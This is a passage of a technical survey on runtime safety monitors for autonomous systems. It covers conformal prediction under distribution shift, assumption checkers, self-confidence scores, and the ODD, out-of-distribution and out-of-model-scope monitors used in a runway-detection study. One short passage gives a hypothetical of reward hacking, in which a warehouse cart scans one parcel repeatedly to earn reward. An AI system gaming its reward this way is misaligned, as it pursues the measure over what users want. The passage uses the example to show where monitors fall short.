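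*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates what a shift can cost. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions of failures give to any one event. A promised miss rate of ε then becomes at most

ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²).

With 50 past failures, a promised rate of 10% and a d of only 0.05, the limit rises to almost 20%.

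If engineers know how large the shift can be, they can allow for it in advance. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) widens the safety margin so that the guarantee holds for every shift up to a stated size. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) extends the approach to requirements about space as well as time. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, generates artificial data for the changed surroundings and adds a margin for the difference between the artificial and real data. Each method adds an assumption about the size of the shift, which engineers rarely know before the system meets the new conditions.

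Another approach adjusts the threshold during operation. Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, explain the standard rule:

αₖ₊₁ = αₖ + γ(α − eₖ).

Here α is the error rate the engineers want, αₖ is the setting at step k, γ is the step size, and eₖ is 1 if the last prediction failed and 0 otherwise. A lower setting means wider margins. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, each failure lowers the setting by 0.045, and each success raises it by 0.005. In the long run the error rate approaches 10%, even if conditions keep changing. But this guarantee covers only the average, so the errors may all occur just after a change.

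The standard rule also makes the same correction for a near miss as for a catastrophe. Wu and colleagues make the correction larger when the violation is more severe, and in their experiments this led to fewer and less severe violations. Any such rule still makes corrections only after errors have occurred, which is acceptable for small prediction errors but not for collisions.

Engineers can instead make the calibration data more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied failure detectors for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It added runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the detectors' training and calibration data. This improved failure detection in all four combinations of model and setting tested, two in simulation and two on real robots.

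The improvement started from a low baseline, however. The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. For one of the two models tested on real robots, the original detector had an F1 score of 0.41 and the improved one 0.54, while an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. For the other model, the improved detector scored 0.81, and an alarm on every run would have scored 0.77.

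## The knowledge and offline work that checkers need

Rajaprakash and colleagues collected more varied runs for their failure detectors, but engineers also have other work to do before a monitor can run. The table compares what different kinds of monitor need. "Failed runs" are recorded or simulated runs in which an assumption was violated or the system failed.

| Kind of monitor | List of assumptions | Formal model | Proof | Failed runs | Calibration data | Thresholds |
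|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written check, such as the drone's tilt limit | yes | no | only to show what the check guarantees | no | no | yes |
| Comparison of the system with its model | contained in the model | yes | for some methods | no | no | tolerances for noise |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | yes | no | no | yes | for accurate probabilities | time limit and required probability |
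| Confidence composition | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | alarm level |
| Risk diagram | threats and barriers | the diagram | no | yes | no | alarm level |
| Conformal alarm | no | no | no | yes | the same runs | acceptable miss rate |
| Scores from simulating the robot's own decisions | no | of the decision problem | no | no | no | performance standards |
| Condition computed from a model of the controller | computed | yes | computed | no | no | safety limits |
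| Boundary learned from simulation | candidate features | of the surroundings | no | yes | no | safety limits |

Methods that do without a list of assumptions need a model or a collection of failures instead.

### The effort in one study

Cao and colleagues measured part of this work for their maze robot. Its mapper, planner and controller took about 1,100 lines of code, while the self-assessment, including the checkers and the forecasting program, took over 2,700. Lines of code are a rough measure, but the researchers also had the impression that the self-assessment was more work. Very little of that work went into the progress checkers.

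These figures don't include the 82 training runs. They also come from a simulation, and the researchers found it harder to write checkers for the physical robot arm.

Instead of building checkers, the team could have spent the time making the robot better at its task. Cao and colleagues consider that the right choice if the robot never fails or nobody needs to know when it does. If an unnoticed failure would have serious consequences, a less capable robot that recognises its failures may be preferable. They also suspect, but did not test, that writing down what an algorithm assumes helps designers improve it, which would offset some of the work of building checkers, as often happens with software tests.

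### Fewer checkers or more

To test whether all the checkers were necessary, the researchers repeated the maze forecasts with only some of them, such as those for the sensors, the motors or the generators' outputs. Once 10% of the robot's time had passed, every subset separated successes from failures well. Before that, the motor and output checkers did worse than the others. The sensor checkers offered the best trade-off because they separated the two outcomes well and took relatively little work.

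One reason is that violations tend to occur together. Camera noise often set off the motor checkers too, so checking the camera alone gave much of the information. Timing probably also matters, since a weak motor cannot be detected until the robot moves.

The test favored the sensor checkers, however, because every run combined a camera disturbance with a wheel disturbance. Sensor checkers would detect nothing wrong on a robot with a clear camera and a damaged wheel. Cao and colleagues do not recommend sensor checkers alone for other systems. They also identified the best subset only after writing all the checkers, so the finding saves work only on later, similar robots.

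Extra checkers can help when individual ones are unreliable, as in the run where the arm's forecast stayed favourable despite a slight change in lighting. The brightness and table-state checkers would have taken considerable effort to make robust, but the checkers for visible and missing blocks were easier to write and made up for their weaknesses.

This works because the program bases its forecast on which past runs the current run most resembles. Suppose that eight checkers reported violations in past failures and none did in past successes. If one of the eight now raises a false alarm, the current run differs from the successes in one score and from the failures in seven, so the program still forecasts success. With only that one checker, the same false alarm would make the run match the failures exactly. The other seven help only if they do not make the same mistake at the same time.

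### How test conditions multiply

Each additional yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible combinations. Twenty conditions give 1,048,576 combinations, and testing each for one minute would take about two years. The maze robot had more than 20 checkers and 82 training runs.

Engineers can reduce the number of tests by testing only a few violations at a time. With 20 conditions, there is one case with no violations, 20 with one and 190 with two, for a total of 211 tests. The grid-maze study partly supports this approach, since forecasts trained on single false assumptions also worked for pairs.

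But some violations are harmful only in combination. The warehouse cart sees an obstacle 8 m ahead while driving at 4 m/s. If its brakes deliver 1.6 m/s² instead of 2, it stops after 7 m. If the brakes are fine but its computer reacts in 0.8 s instead of 0.5, it stops after 7.2 m. With both faults it needs 8.2 m and hits the obstacle. Testing violations in pairs would reveal this crash but miss one that requires three faults.

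The number of combinations grows faster when conditions can take more than two values. For the runway system TaxiNet, Torfah and colleagues considered 16 times of day, 6 types of cloud, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions and the presence or absence of skid marks. Even these five coarse features have 6,144 combinations.

### Five objections to checking assumptions

Israelsen and Ahmed give five reasons why explicit checks of assumptions are not enough, the first being that designers cannot list every assumption. Cao and colleagues rely on progress checkers to cover assumptions that designers miss, but these checkers respond only after task performance has begun to decline.

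Cao and colleagues also suggest reusing checkers. Many robots share software such as the motion-planning library MoveIt, whose developers could publish a list of its assumptions with ready-made checkers. This would save work, but any gap in the list would affect every robot that relied on it. The papers Li and colleagues surveyed, for example, stated few assumptions about sensing. A library's developers also cannot list assumptions that arise only when somebody combines the library with a particular camera and arm.

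Running all the checks could take more computation than making the decisions, depending on what the checks examine. The search drone's monitors could run on a very small computer, but the image monitors on ReSonAte's simulated car slowed its driving decisions considerably. Engineers can save computation by leaving out checkers whose results duplicate those of others.

Designers also cannot know in advance which assumptions will matter, or every way they could fail. Correlation between checkers helps here too, since a checker written for one fault may respond to another. It did not help the grid-maze robot that kept hitting a wall, because the robot's alignment checkers took several moves to respond. The sensor checkers succeeded, but the researchers discovered this only afterwards, so their success does not show that designers can identify the right assumptions in advance.

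Israelsen and Ahmed add that a violation may change the chance of success without deciding the outcome. In their example, a delivery truck that has to avoid a motorcycle gang might get through because the motorcycles happen to break down. This criticism is valid for monitors that report only violations, but it applies less to assumption-alignment tracking, whose forecasts allow for harmless violations.

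The last objection concerns reward hacking, in which a program earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Israelsen and Ahmed note that this can happen without violating any design assumption. Suppose the warehouse cart earns a reward for each parcel it scans at the dock and learns to scan the same parcel repeatedly. Its brakes grip, its camera is clear, and a progress checker that counts scans would show excellent results. Only a separate measure, such as the number of parcels that leave the dock, would reveal the problem.

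One could argue that the designers falsely assumed that more scans mean more deliveries, which would make reward hacking another case of an unlisted assumption. Either way, progress checkers help only if they measure what the user wants rather than what the program is rewarded for.

These objections show that passing every check does not guarantee that a robot will succeed. But the maze results suggest that even a small, incomplete set of checks can give useful warnings.

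### Simulating the robot's own decisions

Israelsen and Ahmed propose a complementary method, factorized machine self-confidence, which assesses how the robot makes decisions and the likely results, rather than checking assumptions one by one. The robot needs an explicit decision model, typically a Markov decision process. This specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. A program called a solver uses the model to work out what the robot should do.

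The method has five factors, each with its own score:

- whether the model expresses what the user wants;
- whether the model and data describe the real world well enough;
- whether the solver finds good plans;
- whether those plans are likely to lead to acceptable results;
- what past experience suggests about the task.

Only the scores for the solver and the expected results are worked out in detail.

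To score the expected results, the robot simulates its plan many times and compares each total reward with a standard set by a person. Let G be the average amount by which the results exceed the standard, counting results below it as zero, and let L be the average shortfall, counting results above it as zero. In the simplest version, the score is

(G − L) / (G + L).

It ranges from −1, if every result falls short, to 1, if every result exceeds the standard. The first row below is an example from the paper, and the others are invented:

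| Results relative to the standard | G | L | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 above or 5 below, equally likely | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 above (75%) or 1 below (25%) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 above (99%) or 33 below (1%) | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The score is not a probability of success. In the first row it is 0.67, although the chance of meeting the standard is 0.5. The last two rows have the same score despite very different risks. Israelsen and Ahmed recognise this ambiguity and suggest variants, including one that compares only the probabilities of good and bad results.

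In tests on the delivery truck, the score indicated no chance of success on a road network where the gang was certain to catch the truck, and it rose on networks with more escape routes. The truck used the best possible plan in each case, so a low score reflected a hard task rather than bad planning.

The solver's score addresses bad planning by comparing the rewards from the truck's solver with those from a trusted solver that has more time and computing power. The trusted solver may be too slow to use on the road, so the researchers ran it beforehand on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict its results on new road networks.

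In a direct comparison on a network with 13 intersections, solvers that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well as the trusted solver, which looked 9 steps ahead. On a network with 45 intersections, solvers that looked 7 or 10 steps ahead did much worse than a trusted solver that looked 25 steps ahead. A truck that plans well in a small town may therefore plan badly in a larger one, even if its sensors and motors work properly.

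Such scores can also help human supervisors. In a study where 255 participants approved or cancelled simulated deliveries, those who saw both scores completed more deliveries on average than those who saw one score or none.

The method requires different preparation than a list of checkers does. Somebody has to build the decision model, set the standards, provide a trusted solver and generate training problems. Robots that learn what to do without a model of the consequences are harder to assess because they cannot easily simulate complete outcomes.

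A more serious limitation is that both finished scores are calculated as if the decision model were correct. Suppose the gang starts to ambush trucks at a narrow bridge, but the model still represents it as chasing them through the streets. The truck would simulate thousands of safe trips across the bridge and report a high score. The factor for model validity is meant to detect such errors, but it has no finished score, and the model can't be compared with recorded trips before the first trip on a new network. The factor for the user's intentions, which would address reward hacking, is also unfinished. Israelsen and Ahmed exclude errors in perception.

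### Computing the condition from the controller

Engineers can sometimes compute a component's requirements instead of writing them by hand. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this for TaxiNet, whose estimates in their study include the aircraft's heading as well as its position. They computed which estimates would let the rest of the system keep the aircraft safe, without analysing the network itself.

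Let M be the controller together with the aircraft's motion, N the camera together with the network, and P the safety requirement. The method computes a condition A such that

M and N together satisfy P if and only if N satisfies A.

The paper calls A the weakest assumption because it rules out only behaviour that could lead to a violation. The computation proceeds as follows:

1. Engineers describe the controller and the aircraft's motion as a system with finitely many states. In the simplest version, the aircraft is left of the centreline, near it or right of it, and points left, straight ahead or right.
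2. They mark the unsafe states, in which the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or has turned more than 35° away from it.
3. A program first checks that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. This reveals errors in the controller itself.
4. The program then allows any estimate at any time and works backwards from the unsafe states to find the sequences of estimates that lead to them. The remaining sequences satisfy the condition.

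During operation, the aircraft does not know its true position, which is why it needs the network. The researchers therefore also computed a stricter condition that refers only to the estimates, and a monitor can check it directly. The table traces what happens if the network wrongly reports twice that the aircraft is left of the centreline:

| Step | Aircraft in the model | Network's estimate | Controller's command | Result |
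|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | near the centreline, pointing straight ahead | left, straight ahead | turn right | safe, but the aircraft is now on the right and points right |
| 2 | right, pointing right | left, straight ahead | turn right | the turn would exceed 35°, so the monitor raises an alarm |

The first error breaks no rule because the controller can still correct it. The monitor detects the second error as soon as the estimate arrives, before the aircraft turns.

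The computation also shows which errors are harmless. When the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the centreline and points between 11.66° and 35° to the right, the controller still correctly turns left if the network reports that the aircraft is near the centreline and pointing right, or that it is on the right and pointing straight ahead. The researchers' industrial partner uses such results to write requirements for the network.

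The monitors are much smaller than the model of the controller and aircraft. With 9 possible estimates, the model had 99 states and the monitor had 7. With 303, the model had 92,709 states and the monitor had 301. Computing the larger monitor took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

However, the guarantee applies only to the model, where the starting position and the commands alone determine where the aircraft is. The monitor therefore effectively works out the position from past commands. If a crosswind pushes the real aircraft sideways, that position is wrong, and the monitor may accept an estimate that leads the aircraft off the taxiway.

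Experts still have to supply the model, the safety limits and the intervals into which they divide position and heading. Estimating how often the monitor would raise an alarm required another 11,108 images from the partner to measure how often the network makes each kind of error. For some systems, the network's estimates alone may not contain enough information to guarantee safety, in which case the computation finds no usable condition. *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath, 2024) extends the idea to components whose behaviour engineers describe with probabilities or worst-case limits.

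### Learning a boundary from simulation

An operator cannot tell from a condition on the network's outputs when the network is likely to go wrong. Torfah and colleagues used simulations to learn the weather, times of day and runway conditions in which TaxiNet keeps the aircraft near the centreline.

They first described the possible surroundings in Scenic, a language for specifying random scenes. Each scene had a time between 6 am and 6 pm, a type of cloud and an amount of rain, and the aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline. They then ran 500 simulations, in which the aircraft was required to get within 2.5 m of the centreline within 10 s and stay there. To label each moment, they skipped the next five time steps, so that the monitor would warn in advance, and checked the ten after that. They labelled the moment safe if the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of those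 ten.

A program learned a decision tree from these labels. The tree is a series of simple questions about the conditions that leads to a verdict. It can handle many combinations at once because a question such as "Is it after noon?" divides all of them into two groups. People can also read the tree. The researchers did not give the tree the camera images or the network's estimates, since those might be wrong exactly when the monitor needed them.

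The first monitor used the weather, the time and the starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow misled the network, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow. Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it.

The researchers found that long black skid marks covered the white centreline there. They trained a second monitor with added information about skid marks over the last ten time steps. This monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on skid marks and switched to a safe controller, a simple program standing in for a human pilot. The controller steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the aircraft had passed the marks.

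The learning program could pick out which of the given features mattered, but it could not add a new one, such as skid marks. People had to look at the failures to find what the first monitor was missing. They also had to provide the simulator, the description of the surroundings and the safety requirement, and choose how far ahead the monitor should warn.

Every feature must also be measurable outside the simulator. The monitors in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), for example, read only a simulated model of the world, which records information such as casualties, landing zones and planned routes. In a real mission, people or sensors would have to supply this information. An aircraft on a real runway would need a map of the skid marks or a reliable way to detect them.

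The learned boundary also applies to only one version of the network. If the engineers retrained TaxiNet to cope with the shadow, the old monitor would raise needless alarms on clear afternoons, so they would have to run new simulations and learn the boundary again.

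## Three kinds of unsuitable input: outside the design domain, the training data or the model's competence

The boundary that Torfah and colleagues learned for TaxiNet shows in which weather, at which hours and on which runways the network tends to fail. It gives no warning when the network misreads an ordinary picture in good conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for rejecting an image: the system was not designed for these conditions, the training data contained nothing like the image, or the network gets this image wrong. The team tested a monitor for each reason on a network that locates the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft.

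### Definitions

Let x be an image, f(x) the network's output and Ω(x) the correct output. The definitions rely on three sets of images:

- the operational design domain (ODD), which here means all images that meet the conditions in the engineers' specification;
- the in-distribution set, which contains images from the same distribution as the training data;
- the model scope, which contains the images for which f(x) = Ω(x).

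The idea of a model scope comes from Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. Each type of monitor looks for images outside one of these sets:

| Monitor | Should reject x if | Question | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | x is outside the ODD | Did the engineers design the system for these conditions? | whether the network works in them |
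| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | x is inside the ODD but outside the in-distribution set | Does the image resemble the training data? | whether the network misreads it |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | f(x) ≠ Ω(x) | Is the network wrong about this image? | why, and whether the system should be operating here at all |

Most researchers use "OOD" for any input unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues use it more narrowly, excluding inputs outside the ODD so that the categories do not overlap. They also allow an OOD monitor to use only the image and other sensor data. They class any monitor that reads the network's internal values or output as an OMS monitor, even if its inventors called it an OOD detector. An odd internal value can come from an unusual image or from a network that misinterprets a normal one, and the monitor can't distinguish the two causes.

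A monitor cannot apply the OMS definition directly during a landing, because Ω(x) is unknown. It can only check for signs of an error. Engineers can measure beforehand how well it does this, using images for which they know the answer. The model scope is also specific to one network, so retraining changes it even if the ODD and the training data stay the same.

### A runway detector for daylight

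Suppose engineers specify a runway detector for daylight landings. Under these definitions, ideal monitors would respond as follows:

| Image | Detector's output | ODD monitor | OOD monitor | OMS monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | correct | alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Daylight, markings absent from the training data | correct | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Daylight, markings absent from the training data | wrong | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
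| Daylight, ordinary runway | wrong | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Daylight, ordinary runway | correct | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |

The alarm at night is justified even though the detector was correct, because the engineers tested it only by day and one correct answer at night is little evidence that the next will be correct. In the fourth row, the detector may have mistaken a road beside the runway for the runway's edge. The conditions and the image are both ordinary, so only an OMS monitor could catch the error.

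Real monitors overlap more than this. A night image is dark, for example, so an OOD monitor that measures brightness would reject it too.

### A rule for the design domain

The ODD of Dario and colleagues has four conditions. The runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, the whole runway is visible, and the landing takes place in clear daylight without fog or rain. Their monitor checks only the cone. It takes the aircraft's position and orientation, which satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply, and compares six numbers with fixed limits. The readings in this table are invented:

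| Quantity | Limits | Reading | Within limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles | 2 | yes |
| Vertical path angle | −3.8° to −2.2° | −3° | yes |
| Lateral path angle | −4° to 4° | 1° | yes |
| Roll | −10° to 10° | 12° | no |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° | −3° | yes |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° | 2° | yes |

One value is outside its limits, so the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it. People can easily read and verify such a rule. But it doesn't cover fog or darkness, because the image collection has no data on weather or lighting.

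A network can have tighter limits than the aircraft that carries it. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi to look for people on its landing site. The drone could fly at up to 100 m and 15 m/s, but the ODD of its person detector covered only heights from 20 to 50 m and speeds up to 10 m/s, because people look smaller from higher up and speed can blur the image. At 60 m, the drone would be within its own limits but outside the detector's ODD.

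The team chose these values using the available training data and engineering judgement. A program can also learn such limits, as one did for TaxiNet. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* presents a framework for learning them.

Torens and colleagues check an image's brightness against a fixed limit that ensures usable pictures and against the range of brightness in the training images. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, the fixed minimum is 40, and the darkest training image has a brightness of 90. An image at 60 is then usable but darker than any image the network was trained on.

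### Scores for unfamiliar images

The OOD monitor in the landing study uses limits of the latter kind. It computes four numbers for each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. Before deployment, the researchers computed the same numbers for all training images and fitted a curve to each. They set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four numbers is outside its limits.

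These numbers hardly depend on what the image shows. A runway with unfamiliar markings can have normal brightness and edges, so this monitor could miss it.

An autoencoder takes the whole picture into account. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. It usually reconstructs images like those in its training data better than others, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar image. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined an autoencoder with a martingale test, which is a running bet like the one in Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor. They used it on a simulated car whose network estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead:

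1. Before deployment, they trained the autoencoder on the 8,160 images that had trained the distance network. They then recorded its reconstruction errors on 2,040 other images from the same conditions.
2. While the car drives, the autoencoder produces N slightly different reconstructions of each camera image, which give N errors.
3. The monitor converts each error into a p-value, the share of the 2,040 recorded errors that are at least as large. If 102 of them are, p is 0.05.
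4. It combines the N p-values into one number M, which is large if many of them are small.
5. It adds up the evidence over successive images and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold.

The formula for M is

M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1) × … × εp_N^(ε−1)) dε.

Each value of ε is a different bet that the p-values are small, and the integral averages over all of these bets. At ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the wealth by 1/(2√p), which is 5 for a p of 0.01 and about 0.71 for a p of 0.5. Ten p-values of 0.01 would multiply the wealth by almost ten million, while ten p-values of 0.5 would multiply it by about 0.03. For familiar images, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair.

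To add up the evidence, the monitor computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ₋₁ − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance δ keeps S near zero on familiar roads. In one setting, N was 10, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If log M stays at 16, S grows by 10 with each image and passes the threshold at the 16th, which takes 0.8 s at 20 images per second.

Successive camera images resemble each other, so a single bet across all of them would grow even on a familiar road. The monitor therefore starts a new bet for each image. Its alarm threshold comes from trial runs and lacks the false-alarm guarantee that Giacobbe and colleagues prove for their method.

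Cai and Koutsoukos trained the networks on images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 100. They then simulated 200 approaches to a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h. In 92 of these, the rain rose above 20, which changed the images but not the tyres' grip. With the monitor set as described above, it detected all 92, on average 0.93 s after the rain passed 20, and raised no false alarms in the other 108.

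Producing ten reconstructions took about 37 ms, compared with 4 ms for the distance network. With 20 reconstructions, the monitor took 75 ms, longer than the 50 ms between images. A second version replaces the autoencoder with a network that maps familiar images close to a central point, and uses each image's distance from that point as the score. This version computes M from the last N images and took about 2 ms.

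In another test, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving network. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. The lines were unfamiliar in every run, and the monitor had no information on whether they would affect the steering.

One remedy, suggested in Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, is to give more weight to reconstruction errors in the parts of the image that influence the network's output. By Dario and colleagues' definition, this would no longer be a pure OOD monitor, because the weighting depends on the network.

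### Checks inside the network

The OMS monitor in the landing study follows a design that *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced for image classifiers. Engineers run the trained network on its training images and, for each image it classifies correctly, record the values of the neurons in a layer near the output. They divide each class's records into clusters and define a box for each cluster by the lowest and highest value of each neuron.

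In the paper's small example, the layer has two neurons. For one class, the first neuron's values ranged from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns a new image to this class, the monitor accepts the result when the neurons' values are 0.02 and 0.35, but rejects it when they are 0.02 and 0.45.

A point inside the box may still belong to a different class, because the box includes combinations of values that never occurred together in training, such as 0.04 and 0.39 in this example. Clustering helps because several small boxes contain less empty space than one large box.

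The monitor in *Outside the Box* was designed to detect objects from classes the network had never learned. Guérin and colleagues, and later Dario and colleagues, used the same kind of monitor to detect errors from any cause. Other OMS monitors reject results with low confidence, compare several networks, or check whether a detected object disappears from one image to the next.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently, calling an image out of model scope if the network's internal values lack the features it normally relies on, such as runway edges and threshold markings. The researchers broke these values down into 512 recurring patterns. A simple classifier that checked for about 34 of them distinguished images with a runway from those without one, with an area under the ROC curve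 of 0.96.

This result does not show that the monitor detects the network's errors, because the test counted every image with a runway as one the monitor should accept, however large the error. The network locates the runway's four corners, and its median error was 1.9 pixels. According to the paper, an error above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres.

### The landing experiment

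Dario and colleagues took their images from LARD, a public collection of runway pictures. Its training set contains 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept the 7,868 (64%) that were inside the approach cone and split them into 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. They then trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, for 20 passes over the data.

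The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, one runway per image. The detector marks a runway with a rectangle. The researchers counted a detection as correct if the detected and true rectangles shared at least 70% of the area they covered together. They counted an image as an error if the detector missed the runway or marked something else.

First, the ODD monitor checked the cone, and then the OOD monitor checked the four image properties. The detector then processed the image, and the OMS monitor compared the detector's internal values with its boxes. The study reports safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct results rejected), each as a share of all images. The last column of the table is derived from these measures.

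| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
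| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The detector's precision was 0.869 and its recall was 0.781. With one runway per image, that recall means the detector made errors on at least 21.9% of the images, slightly more than the 20.2% in the table.

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gain of 9.7% is not far below the sum of the separate gains, 12.7%. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have reduced the missed errors from 20.2% to 12.0%, so most of the drop to 10.5% comes from using fewer images. The detector was still wrong on more than one in six of the images that passed all three monitors.

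About 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. The error rate among all images was 20%. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two raised the rejection rate from 28% to 41% but did not lower the error rate among accepted images.

These measures penalize the ODD monitor for some correct rejections. It is meant to reject any image from outside the cone, but the rejection counts against it if the detector reads that image correctly.

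In a second experiment, the researchers degraded the test images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not respond. Here are six of the 15 cases:

| Corruption | Errors without a monitor | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct results rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
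| Brightness, weak | 28.1% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Random noise, weak | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Random noise, strong | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

Under medium defocus blur and random noise, the OOD monitor caught every error by rejecting nearly every image. Rejecting so many is sensible under strong noise, where the detector was usually wrong, but under weak noise the detector was right on two thirds of the images. Under medium frosted blur, the monitor caught only about one in six errors.

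In strong noise, the OMS monitor rejected 46% of the correct results and only 6% of the errors, possibly because it examines the internal values behind each detected runway. If noise makes the detector miss the runway, the monitor may have nothing to examine.

The categories also depend on the available sensors. The study's ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor has no weather data and leaves the fog images to the OOD monitor. Dario and colleagues argue that frequent rejections are acceptable for such corruptions because they are rare in practice, but they consider the present loss of availability too large for safety-critical systems.

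### Is unfamiliarity a good substitute for error?

The painted lines and the landing experiment both support an argument that Guérin and colleagues made in 2022. A monitor for a neural network is meant to stop wrong results, but researchers often test whether it detects unfamiliar images, on the assumption that the network handles familiar ones correctly. Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar images is a poor proxy for detecting wrong results.

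It is often unclear which images count as unfamiliar. In one experiment, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% when the brightness factor of the test images was raised from 1 to 2, and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. The brightness at which these images become "out of distribution" is a matter of choice. Similarity is also difficult to measure for inputs as large as images.

Even with a clear boundary, the unfamiliar images would not be exactly the ones that cause errors. A perfect OOD detector would still waste good results by rejecting unfamiliar images for which the network's output is correct, and it would accept familiar images for which the output is wrong.

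To measure this, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting exactly the images they knew were unfamiliar. They paired each of three common image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images and tested two networks on all 27 combinations. When the unfamiliar images showed objects from unknown classes, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or manipulated by an attacker.

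The figure of 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misreads 5% of familiar images and every image of an unknown object. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. If only 100 of 10,000 images in operation show unknown objects, the same detector catches 100 of 595 errors, or 17%.

The choice of test also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. They therefore recommend testing monitors on the network's actual errors, which is easy because the test images have labels. Most existing OOD methods could still be used, and the tests would still include both familiar and unfamiliar images.

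They also found that a box monitor improves slightly if its training data exclude the images that the network misclassified. It caught 77% of errors instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues adopted this step.

OOD monitors are still worth keeping as a separate category. They can reject an image before the network processes it, and engineers learn more from an alarm about brightness than from one about the values of hidden neurons. In the landing study, they also caught far more errors than the OMS monitor on most of the corrupted images, though with a major drawback. According to Torens and colleagues, guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to monitor both the ODD and the training distribution.

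The best reason is statistical: a measured error rate applies only to inputs like those in the test.

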